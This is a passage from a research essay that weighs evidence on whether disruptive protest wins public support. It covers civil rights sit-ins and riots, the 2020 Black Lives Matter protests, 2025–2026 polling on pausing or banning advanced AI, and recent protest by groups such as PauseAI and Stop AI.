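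Schwartz found no sign that events most white people disliked had stopped the long-term growth in support for integration. Opinion on the pace of change was less stable. According to Gallup, 32% of Americans in 1962 thought the Kennedy administration was pushing integration too fast, 35% thought the pace was about right and 11% thought it was not fast enough. The share who thought the government was moving too fast rose sharply between March and May 1965, mostly in the North.

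Large civil rights demonstrations were spreading to northern cities at the time, and Schwartz suggests that northern whites disliked them closer to home. Opposition then eased slightly. However, the question was about the government's policy, and Congress was also considering a voting rights law that spring. That law had 76% support in April, so northerners may have become impatient with pressure for change in their own cities without turning against voting rights in Alabama.

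White southerners lived closest to the main protests, and most of them opposed desegregation. But Andrews, Beyerlein and Tucker Farnum argue in *The legitimacy of protest* that living near protests may have led some white southerners to view the movement more favourably. If so, living near protests does not always make opponents more hostile.

### Sit-ins in 334 southern cities

On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By mid-April, students had held sit-ins in more than 60 cities. The sit-ins are a useful test of disruption because the students made a specific demand, and many similar cities had no sit-in and can be used for comparison.

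In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) studied 334 cities in 14 southern and border states. They recorded whether each city had a sit-in between 1 February and 14 April 1960, before any southern city in the study had desegregated its lunch counters in response. They used lists from the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, to identify cities where at least one lunch counter had begun serving Black customers.

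By the end of 1961, 41 of the 66 cities with early sit-ins (62%) had a desegregated lunch counter, compared with 18% of the other 268 cities. Sit-ins were more common in places with many Black college students and less support for segregation, where change may have been easier anyway. After Biggs and Andrews adjusted for these and many other differences, a sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't) by about five.

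The result held in several checks, including comparisons limited to cities in the same state. The estimate was even larger with a second civil rights organisation's list of desegregated cities. The sit-ins were not randomly assigned, so some unmeasured difference between the cities could still explain part of the effect. Desegregating one lunch counter was also a modest gain in a city where the hotels, cinemas and schools remained segregated.

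The sit-ins are nevertheless strong evidence that disruption can win concessions where much of the local public opposes the goal. The students did not need to persuade most white voters. Shops depended partly on Black customers, who could stay away, and the conflict could discourage white people from shopping downtown, even if they favoured segregation. Shop owners had to weigh these losses against the risk that white customers would boycott them if they desegregated.

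Moderates also seem to have mattered. Desegregation was more likely where the NAACP, an older and more established organisation, had more members, although its ordinary branches did not make sit-ins more likely. In most cities, established Black leaders negotiated with white leaders, and the students who had disrupted the shops did not take part directly. This resembles a positive radical flank effect, with moderates turning the students' pressure into an agreement. But Biggs and Andrews did not test whether a large NAACP branch made a sit-in more effective, so sit-ins and NAACP branches may have helped independently.

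### A threshold of resistance

Shuman and colleagues interpret this study as showing that sit-ins worked where resistance was medium to high, with 58% of the vote going to segregationists, but worked least where resistance was extreme. That suggests disruption stops working above some level of resistance, but the original study gives much weaker support for such a threshold.

Biggs and Andrews measured resistance by the share of each county's vote that had gone to strict segregationist candidates for governor. As an illustration, they calculated that a rise in that share from the median of 58% to 98% would reduce the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by three-quarters. By the end of 1961, the link between the segregationist vote and desegregation was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09).

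This calculation estimates how likely a city was to desegregate, with or without a sit-in. The published models don't test for an interaction between sit-ins and the segregationist vote. They assume that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by the same amount everywhere, so they can't show whether sit-ins worked less well in more segregationist places.

Even under that assumption, a sit-in would not add the same number of percentage points everywhere. Suppose a city had a 20% chance of desegregating without a sit-in, or odds of one to four. If a sit-in multiplied those odds by five, the chance would rise to 56%. In a city that started with a quarter of those odds, the same fivefold increase would raise the chance from about 6% to 24%.

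| Invented example | Chance without a sit-in | Chance with a sit-in | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very resistant city | 6% | 24% | 18 points |
| Resistant city | 20% | 56% | 36 points |
| City already likely to desegregate | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The gain is largest in the city where the outcome was most in doubt, smaller in the very resistant city, and smallest where desegregation was likely anyway. This pattern is plausible, and it would mean that disruption does not simply become more useful as local support grows. But the pattern follows from the form of the equation, so it is not independent evidence about how shopkeepers behaved.

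The evidence of a limit is better at the state level. By mid-April 1960, sit-ins had reached every southern state except Mississippi, but at the end of 1961, four Deep South states still had no desegregated lunch counters in the cities studied. At least three of those states had therefore had sit-ins that had not yet succeeded. Public opinion may not have been the only reason, since state governments and police could also make concessions harder.

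Opponents' organisation seems to have mattered as well as their number. The odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 were about five-sixths lower in counties with a white racial organisation, such as a White Citizens' Council. A shopkeeper might have ignored many customers who privately preferred segregation, but a group that could organise a boycott was a greater threat.

The segregationist vote is also a poor measure of what all of a county's residents wanted, because Southern authorities used violence, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A county where 58% of voters chose a segregationist could have had a majority of residents who opposed segregation. Biggs and Andrews also had no county voting figures for the three border states, so they substituted the average. Their study shows that sit-ins could succeed despite strong white resistance, but it doesn't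 identify a segregationist vote share at which they stopped working.

### Riots, moderate funding and votes

The public judged the riots in northern cities in 1964 and in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965 even more harshly than the marches and sit-ins. In August 1964, a Harris poll found that 87% of Americans thought the riots in New York, Rochester and Jersey City had hurt the cause of Black people, while 2% thought they had helped.

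In a California poll taken after the Watts riots and described by Schwartz, 72% of respondents agreed that the riots had drawn attention to bad conditions in Black slums, but 70% also agreed that people had become less sympathetic to the civil rights movement. At least 42% must have agreed with both statements. The second statement was about other people's sympathy, so the answers may exaggerate how many Californians had become less sympathetic themselves.

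Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined how Black protest in the 1960s affected politicians, public opinion and voting. According to Shuman and colleagues, it found that outbreaks of violence made people more likely to see the issue as one of social control and increased the Republican share of the vote. This is a serious objection to the idea that any attention helps, because a riot can make race a more important issue while leading voters to think about crime and order instead of discrimination.

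A Republican vote, however, is only an indirect measure of opposition to civil rights. In 1957, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to approve of the ruling against segregated buses, by 63% to 53%, probably because so many Democrats lived in the South. The parties changed during the 1960s, but people also chose between them for reasons unrelated to race.

Research on the 1992 Los Angeles riots suggests the opposite. The riots, in which 63 people died, followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Support for local policy reforms rose in referendums soon afterwards, especially among people who lived closer to the violence. Shuman and colleagues suggest that violent protest may win concessions only in favourable political settings, such as liberal cities. That would fit both results, since Wasow studied voting in a much more divided country.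 But local reforms and national elections differ in many other ways, so the size of the sympathetic public may not be the explanation.

Moderate civil rights organisations could gain even if the wider public was becoming more hostile. Herbert Haines tracked their outside funding from 1957 to 1970, as parts of the movement became more radical. Shuman and colleagues cite his study as evidence that a violent radical flank can increase support for nonviolent groups. Some donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates because they feared the radicals.

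These donors may not have been typical of the public. In October 1966, a Harris poll found that 85% of white Americans with an opinion thought civil rights demonstrations did more harm than good to the advancement of Black people's rights. In December, 50% of whites thought Martin Luther King Jr. was hurting the cause, and 36% thought he was helping. A moderate group could raise more money from a small number of worried or sympathetic donors while its best-known leaders were failing to persuade most whites. The same gap between fundraising and public opinion appeared after Animal Rising's protest at the Grand National.

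It is also hard to know how much of the increase in funding came from fear of the radicals. The same years included the sit-ins, the Selma marches, two major civil rights laws and King's murder, all of which could have attracted donations. The movement's tactics, demands and rhetoric changed at the same time, so funding totals alone can't show which change donors responded to.

There is little sign that the public drew a sharp contrast between civil rights organisations. In December 1965, Gallup asked people to rate the NAACP and CORE, which had pioneered the sit-in in the 1940s. Among those with an opinion, 40% viewed the NAACP unfavourably and 41% viewed CORE that way. People may have judged the movement as a whole, which is closer to guilt by association than to contrast. But a single poll can't show whether the NAACP would have been more or less popular without CORE.

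Black Americans disagreed about riots more than about sit-ins. According to Gallup, 41% of them thought in 1969 that riots had helped the cause of Black people's rights, and 30% thought riots had hurt it. Sympathisers may therefore forgive violence more readily than other people, but a large minority can still think it counterproductive.

### Black Lives Matter in 2020

*Changes in Support for U.S. Black Movements, 1966–2016* (2021) found that white support for Black protest movements was higher in 2016 than in 1966. In 1966, this support was associated with education, income and liberal attitudes, but by 2016 political polarisation had become the main influence. Political views should therefore predict prior sympathy with Black Lives Matter better than they would have predicted sympathy with the civil rights movement.

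In the summer of 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, millions of people joined Black Lives Matter protests. Most were peaceful, but some involved serious violence. Eric Shuman and colleagues studied the effect of the violence by comparing people in areas that had both peaceful and violent protests with people in areas that had only peaceful protests or none.

The mixed protests raised conservatives' support for the movement's policy goals only in relatively liberal counties. This fits poorly with the simple claim that disruption works on sympathisers, because the people who changed their views were likely opponents. It is more consistent with the idea that some opponents will accept reforms to restore order, provided people around them already favour those reforms.

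Conservatives in liberal counties may also differ from conservatives elsewhere. Many could be moderates who had doubts about the police before the protests, and they may have had more contact with supporters of reform. The result would then resemble the Israeli survey, in which weak opponents moved towards compromise and strong opponents did not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare conservatives with equally firm views in liberal counties and elsewhere.

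The finding also doesn't show that violence helps in general. Peaceful protests accompanied the violence in 2020, so the study can't show what riots would have done on their own. Evidence from other conflicts is mixed. One study found that Israelis who lived closer to Palestinian violence became more willing to make concessions, especially those on the political right, while another found that exposure to violence hardened Israelis' attitudes. Wasow's results suggest that a gain in support for particular policies might come with a loss at elections.

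Changes in opinion during a protest may not last. Northern whites' impatience with the pace of integration grew quickly in the spring of 1965 but had begun to ease by August, and the backlash against Animal Rising faded within six months. Gains among conservatives could fade in the same way once the protests end and the pressure to restore order has gone. However, laws can outlast the opinions that helped produce them. Shuman and colleagues cite research that found the 2020 protests led to state-level police reforms, which a later fall in support for the movement would not automatically repeal.

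### A popular cause nationally and an unpopular one locally

By 1964, civil rights was a popular cause nationally but an unpopular one among white southerners. Whose opinion mattered depended on who could grant the demand. Congress could pass a law that most white southerners rejected, because most other Americans supported it. A shop owner in Alabama had to think about local customers, and a southern governor had to win votes from an electorate that excluded many Black residents.

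The Civil Rights Act therefore fits the issue-level claim fairly well, because the public disliked the protests but favoured the law, which passed. The lunch-counter sit-ins are a better example of a movement achieving an unpopular goal, since they won concessions in places where many white voters supported segregation. Even so, most people outside the South opposed segregated transport, and national chains had to worry about their reputation there. Biggs and Andrews found no evidence, though, that cities with closer ties to the national economy were more likely to desegregate.

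The classification also depends on the demand and the date. A large majority of white Americans supported equal access to public places in December 1963, but most Americans opposed strict enforcement of the new law the following October. Public support for a law on equal service rose from 49% in June 1963, soon after the Birmingham campaign, to 61% seven months later. The protests may have contributed to that rise, in which case the law's popularity was partly a result of disruption as well as a condition that allowed disruption to work.

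## What majorities say about slowing, pausing or stopping AI

In 1964 most Americans supported the Civil Rights Act, but most opposed enforcing it strictly. Opinion on AI has a similar gap between general concern and support for specific measures. People who say that AI is moving too fast may want anything from a safety test to a permanent ban, so a protest group that counts them all as sympathisers could badly overestimate its support.

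By late 2026, the stronger demands had reached Congress. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning programs that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

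### Too fast, and under human control

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Of these, 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought it was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

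In other American polls from 2026, between 44% and 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast. The lowest figure comes from a Politico survey described by Digital Today. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters gave this answer in September. The highest figure comes from a mid-May Economist/YouGov poll, described in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). About two weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 65%, with 22% happy with the pace and 1% wanting it faster. Few people are likely to have changed their minds in two weeks, so a difference of several points between two polls may mean very little.

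Some of the spread also comes from people without an opinion. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 15% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% thought it was moving too fast, close to the AP-NORC figure. The same survey found slightly more optimists than pessimists about AI's future, 44% to 41%, so many people who think AI is moving too fast are probably still optimistic about its future.

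Even larger majorities support human control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

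These statements are easy to agree with. An AI executive who believed the company had its models under control could accept all of them and keep working. The 82% statement amounts to a pause only for someone who thinks no company can demonstrate control yet, and the question didn't measure that belief.

### Slower development

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September poll, says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so some wanted development to continue even though they thought AI might be harmful.

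Public support for slowing AI development predates the alarming news of 2026. A memo by Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow it down. In an Ipsos survey from March 2026, 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The questions differed, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell, but there is little sign of a recent surge either.

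Many pollsters ask people to choose between speed and caution. In a 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances. Gallup found that only 9% wanted the government to put speed ahead of rules for safety and data security, and 11% were unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

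Support was lower when the rules were less specific. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but the group's *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The mention of slower progress may have put some people off, or they may have preferred safety tests to government involvement.

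Fortune reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI models have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A majority in favor of slowing AI therefore includes people who would be satisfied with what an AI company has already proposed.

### A pause, a ban and a permanent stop

Polls that use the word "pause" also find majorities. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from July and August 2025. It asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 67% were in favour, including 36% strongly in favour. The question mentioned "some experts" who had proposed the pause but none who opposed one.

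Also in 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.

That result is hard to reconcile with CBS News's finding that people don't want to stop AI. It also seems high compared with the 30% of Americans who, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, think superhuman AI should never be developed. But the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and voters could give only one answer to both. Some may have supported the bill for its pause and put up with the ban. Others may have wanted to ban superintelligence but keep chatbots and medical AI,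 which would be consistent with not wanting to stop AI as a whole.

Whether a proposal is called a "pause" or a "ban" is not a reliable guide to how strong it is. The statement that Meghan Markle and Steve Bannon signed calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that could be lifted once scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The AI Policy Institute used "ban" for a temporary halt to systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The Future of Life Institute called nearly the same thing a pause. Permanence seems to affect support more than the label does, since the 30% support for a permanent measure is less than half of what most of the temporary proposals attract.

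British results also depend on the details. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports YouGov polling for a campaign group in which 73% favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, a phrase that could describe either a pause or a slowdown. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in which 60% wanted to ban the development of smarter-than-human AI and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. But when the Center for Data Innovation (2024) tested a range of policies on the British public, a ban on new AI research, which would presumably cover research into cancer scans as well as superintelligence, was the only one that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

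These British figures may already be out of date. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern after a series of warnings about AI.

### What the pollster offers instead

The AI Policy Institute's survey included the most informative test of support for a halt, because it compared the same temporary ban with two different alternatives.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Not sure |
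|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban instead of mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

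Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 45. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards.

The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban as mainly a rejection of unregulated AI. This is reasonable, but the wording of the standards option helped that option win. Voters read that companies would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control. Anyone who believed the guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban. Pause campaigners often say that nobody knows how to build such guardrails, and voters might have chosen differently after hearing that argument.

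Still, a real campaign for a pause would face the same choice. Politicians and companies that oppose a pause can offer standards instead, and most people who told Verasight they favoured a pause "until stronger regulations are in place" might be content with the regulations alone.

The survey found a smaller change on data centres. Support for a local ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Australians also tend to favour a middle option when polls offer one. In research for an Australian campaign, the Minderoo Foundation (2026) found that people liked a balanced approach to regulation best, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

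Advocates of tighter regulation paid for many of these polls. These include the surveys by the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Demand Progress and Minderoo, and the September poll in which half of voters said "too fast", which was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. The sponsors' choice of which alternatives to offer respondents probably matters more than any dishonesty in the sampling. A campaigner can get a majority for a pause by leaving out standards as an option, and an AI company could probably get a majority against one by including it. None of the polls discussed here came from an AI company, so it isn't clear how much support a pause would get if respondents also heard the industry's best arguments.

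### China, medicine and electricity bills

The most common argument against slowing AI development is that China won't slow down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), from Fox News, reported that eight in ten American voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as a highly important aim for AI policy, far fewer than said the same about human control.

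America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling project, concluded from a 2024 survey that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could soften Americans' support for restrictions, though 66% still preferred policies that limited rapid development. In a poll that Time reported the same year, large majorities doubted that the United States should race ahead without regulation to compete with China. Neither result shows how competition with China would affect support for a complete pause, which would give China more time to catch up than a safety rule would.

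One way to answer the objection about China is to seek an international agreement, which the Sanders bill would require the United States to do. But Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of 1,002 registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% wanted it to act on its own. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. An international pause might therefore divide the parties more than a domestic one, although it would answer that objection better.

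Researchers at the University of Maryland (2025) found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still ended up favouring five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. This is good evidence that support for regulation can survive a counter-argument, but regulating AI leaves far more room for innovation than pausing it does.

People might be less willing to support a pause if it meant giving up medical advances. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 81% of respondents would prefer to rely on AI and a human together to read a medical scan, compared with 14% who wanted a human alone. None of the pause questions above asked people to weigh a pause against delays in treatments for cancer or dementia. People could react very differently to that trade-off than to "slower progress", which may not seem like a loss to those who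 aren't waiting for a drug.

Cost may instead raise support for a pause on building data centres, since local opponents often worry about their electricity bills and most of them would lose little from a pause. The measured level of opposition depends partly on the question asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of 1,330 adults opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. A later Fox News poll put opposition at 70% of voters, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Opposition may have grown between the polls, or Fox may have done less to encourage neutral answers.

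### How much people care

In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This result is more credible because it was awkward for a group trying to make AI an election issue.

AP-NORC found that eight in ten people call human control of AI highly important. It asked how the government should approach AI, so people didn't have to rank the issue against housing or the price of food. A voter can think it very important to keep AI under control and still never choose a candidate because of it.

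Voters may care more about AI when it affects something they already worry about. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and data centres became a major subject in the 2026 midterm campaigns. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress partly by appealing to fears about data centres, then called for a pause on both construction and new AI models. But people who oppose a data centre don't necessarily sympathise with an AI pause, since a resident who doesn't want a noisy building nearby may have no view on superintelligence.

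AI's low salience leaves room for protest to make it a higher priority, as Extinction Rebellion's blockades seem to have done for the environment in 2019. Many people already agree with the protesters' goal. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Fatalism might be harder to overcome than inattention. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey believed that superhuman AI would be developed regardless of what they wanted. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

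Many people also have no firm view. Demand Progress (2025) found that 20% of 2,000 adults were unsure whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as for developing weapons or blackmailing users. When Verasight and the AI Policy Institute asked about a pause or ban, between 13% and 20% were unsure. These people could decide a close contest, but where a pause leads 67% to 16%, it would keep its majority even if all of them opposed it.

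Other signs suggest that opinion is still changing. Gallup found that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after warming to it for two years, with the largest change among young adults. Polls also differ on which generation worries more. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. According to Fortune's article on the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The questions and samples differed, but the results would probably be more consistent if most people had settled views.

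### Party leaders and their voters

For most of 2026, Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views on AI. If party leaders take opposite sides, many voters may follow them, as Conservative voters in Britain seem to have done on oil and gas licences. Activists could then lose sympathisers in one party even if their tactics stayed the same.

President Trump has opposed slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Sanders leads those who want to slow it, but few Democratic leaders have joined him. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported his call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, and about half didn't reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

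The parties are also divided internally on data centres. The Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio supported some form of moratorium in 2026.

| Poll in 2026 | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% |
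| Data for Progress, September | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI was five points in the YouGov poll and 22 points in the AP-NORC poll less than four months later. Republicans account for more of the difference between the polls than Democrats do, which is consistent with some Republicans having begun to follow Trump after Sanders endorsed a pause.

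The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two polls used different samples and may have worded the answer options differently. The September poll by Data for Progress also found a gap of only nine points, on a much stronger proposal that two left-wing politicians had just announced. If opinion had become partisan, the gap should have been clearest on that question, at least if voters knew who had proposed the bill.

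Voters don't yet seem to associate the issue with one party. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. It also found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so following his position would hurt other Republicans politically. But people who trust neither party have few familiar leaders to reassure them if a protest makes the cause look extreme.

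### Sympathy with an unfamiliar demand

Sympathy with a goal is easiest to measure when people have already thought about the goal, and many people have not thought about superintelligence. In the Center for Data Innovation's 2024 survey, 40% of British adults said they had been unaware that leading AI companies were trying to build it. More people must know by now, but those who learn of a danger and a proposed ban from the same survey question are giving a first impression.

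Polls on banning slaughterhouses suggest that people's first impressions of a proposal can be sincere and still change. A pause on AI might not lose as much support under closer questioning because, unlike a slaughterhouse ban, it wouldn't require most people to change what they eat. But pollsters haven't told respondents which companies would have to stop, how a government would enforce the pause, or how long it might take to prove that a system was safe.

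Many polls with different sponsors and wording find majorities for human control of AI and for a slower pace of development, which is strong evidence of sympathy with a broad goal. Polls also show support for a temporary pause, but much of it seems to come from people who would accept strict standards instead. In the United States, only a minority appears to support a permanent ban when pollsters ask about it separately.

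The number of sympathisers a protest group starts with depends on its demand. A group that asks for guaranteed human control might start with 80% of the public, while one that asks for a pause might start with about two-thirds and lose many of them once the government promises safety tests. Researchers who measure sympathy with such a group should therefore offer respondents mandatory standards as an alternative to its demand.

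## Disruptive protest over AI and the precedents it resembles

Stop AI is the best-known group that breaks the law to oppose AI. It wants a permanent ban, which most Americans don't support. PauseAI protests lawfully and asks for a temporary halt, which is more popular. If the public turns against Stop AI, it will therefore be hard to tell whether people dislike its tactics or its demand.

### Lawful campaigning

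Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt development of the most advanced AI. It organises protests, petitions and lobbying, and rejects violence and lawbreaking. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for some of the polls that found majority support for a pause.

PauseAI's protests are small but seem to be growing. About 300 people came to its London protest in February 2026, then its biggest, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Estimates of the turnout at its London march that November range from hundreds, in Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, to around 1,000, in Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

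Other groups have organised lawful protests. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) covers a July march by hundreds of people to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a coalition that included the Women's March and National Nurses United asked Americans to walk out on 20 October. Supporters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Extinction Rebellion, which had blocked London roads over the climate in 2019, helped to organise a march in the city on 5 December for AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion.

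### Blockades and occupations

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a time in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes Stop AI's demand that the US government shut down OpenAI and any other company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people), and ban AGI permanently. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent.

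On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Police also arrested Reichstadter, a cofounder of Stop AI. The group had said in April that it removed both founders in 2025, but newspapers still call him its cofounder, so the public may blame the group for actions it doesn't control.

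Other people have used disruptive protest against AI companies. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police arrested them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

These AI protests inconvenienced AI companies much more than the public. Estimates based on studies of motorway blockades may therefore be too high, both for how much anger the AI protests cause and for how many people hear about them.

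### Hunger strikes

Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026. Callender was still there on 2 December, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). Reichstadter had already held a hunger strike at the same company.

Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender's demands include that Anthropic stop developing AI and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. But TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and would end the strike if any one were met. One demand was for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", a far smaller concession than closing down.

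Offering the company several ways to end the hunger strike resembles the "constructive disruption" that Shuman and colleagues found could win over resistant observers. However, a hunger strike on a pavement is drastic without necessarily breaking a rule or interrupting anyone's day, so experiments on blockades are a poor guide to how people will react to it.

### Violence and threats

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The suspect had written a manifesto about the existential threat from AI that advocated killing the heads of AI companies, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. A shooting at the same house soon followed.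 Authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI but did not give that motive for the shooting, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026).

PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had no role in the organisation. Stop AI also condemned the attack. It said the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

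Stop AI was more directly connected to an earlier scare. In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner, one of the group's leaders, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence in response.

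Some threats have come from opponents of data centres, who may have no interest in an AI pause. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". A township treasurer in Michigan resigned over death threats, according to the Miami Herald. But The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that tracks political violence, found that credible threats made up only a fraction of the online opposition to data centres.

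### How the public reacted

No published poll, experiment or before-and-after survey seems to have measured how the public reacted to any of these protests or attacks. Social Change Lab said in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

The closest substitute is a pair of national surveys that happened to be conducted before and after the April firebombing. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68% of Americans thought in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, 39%, was also statistically unchanged.

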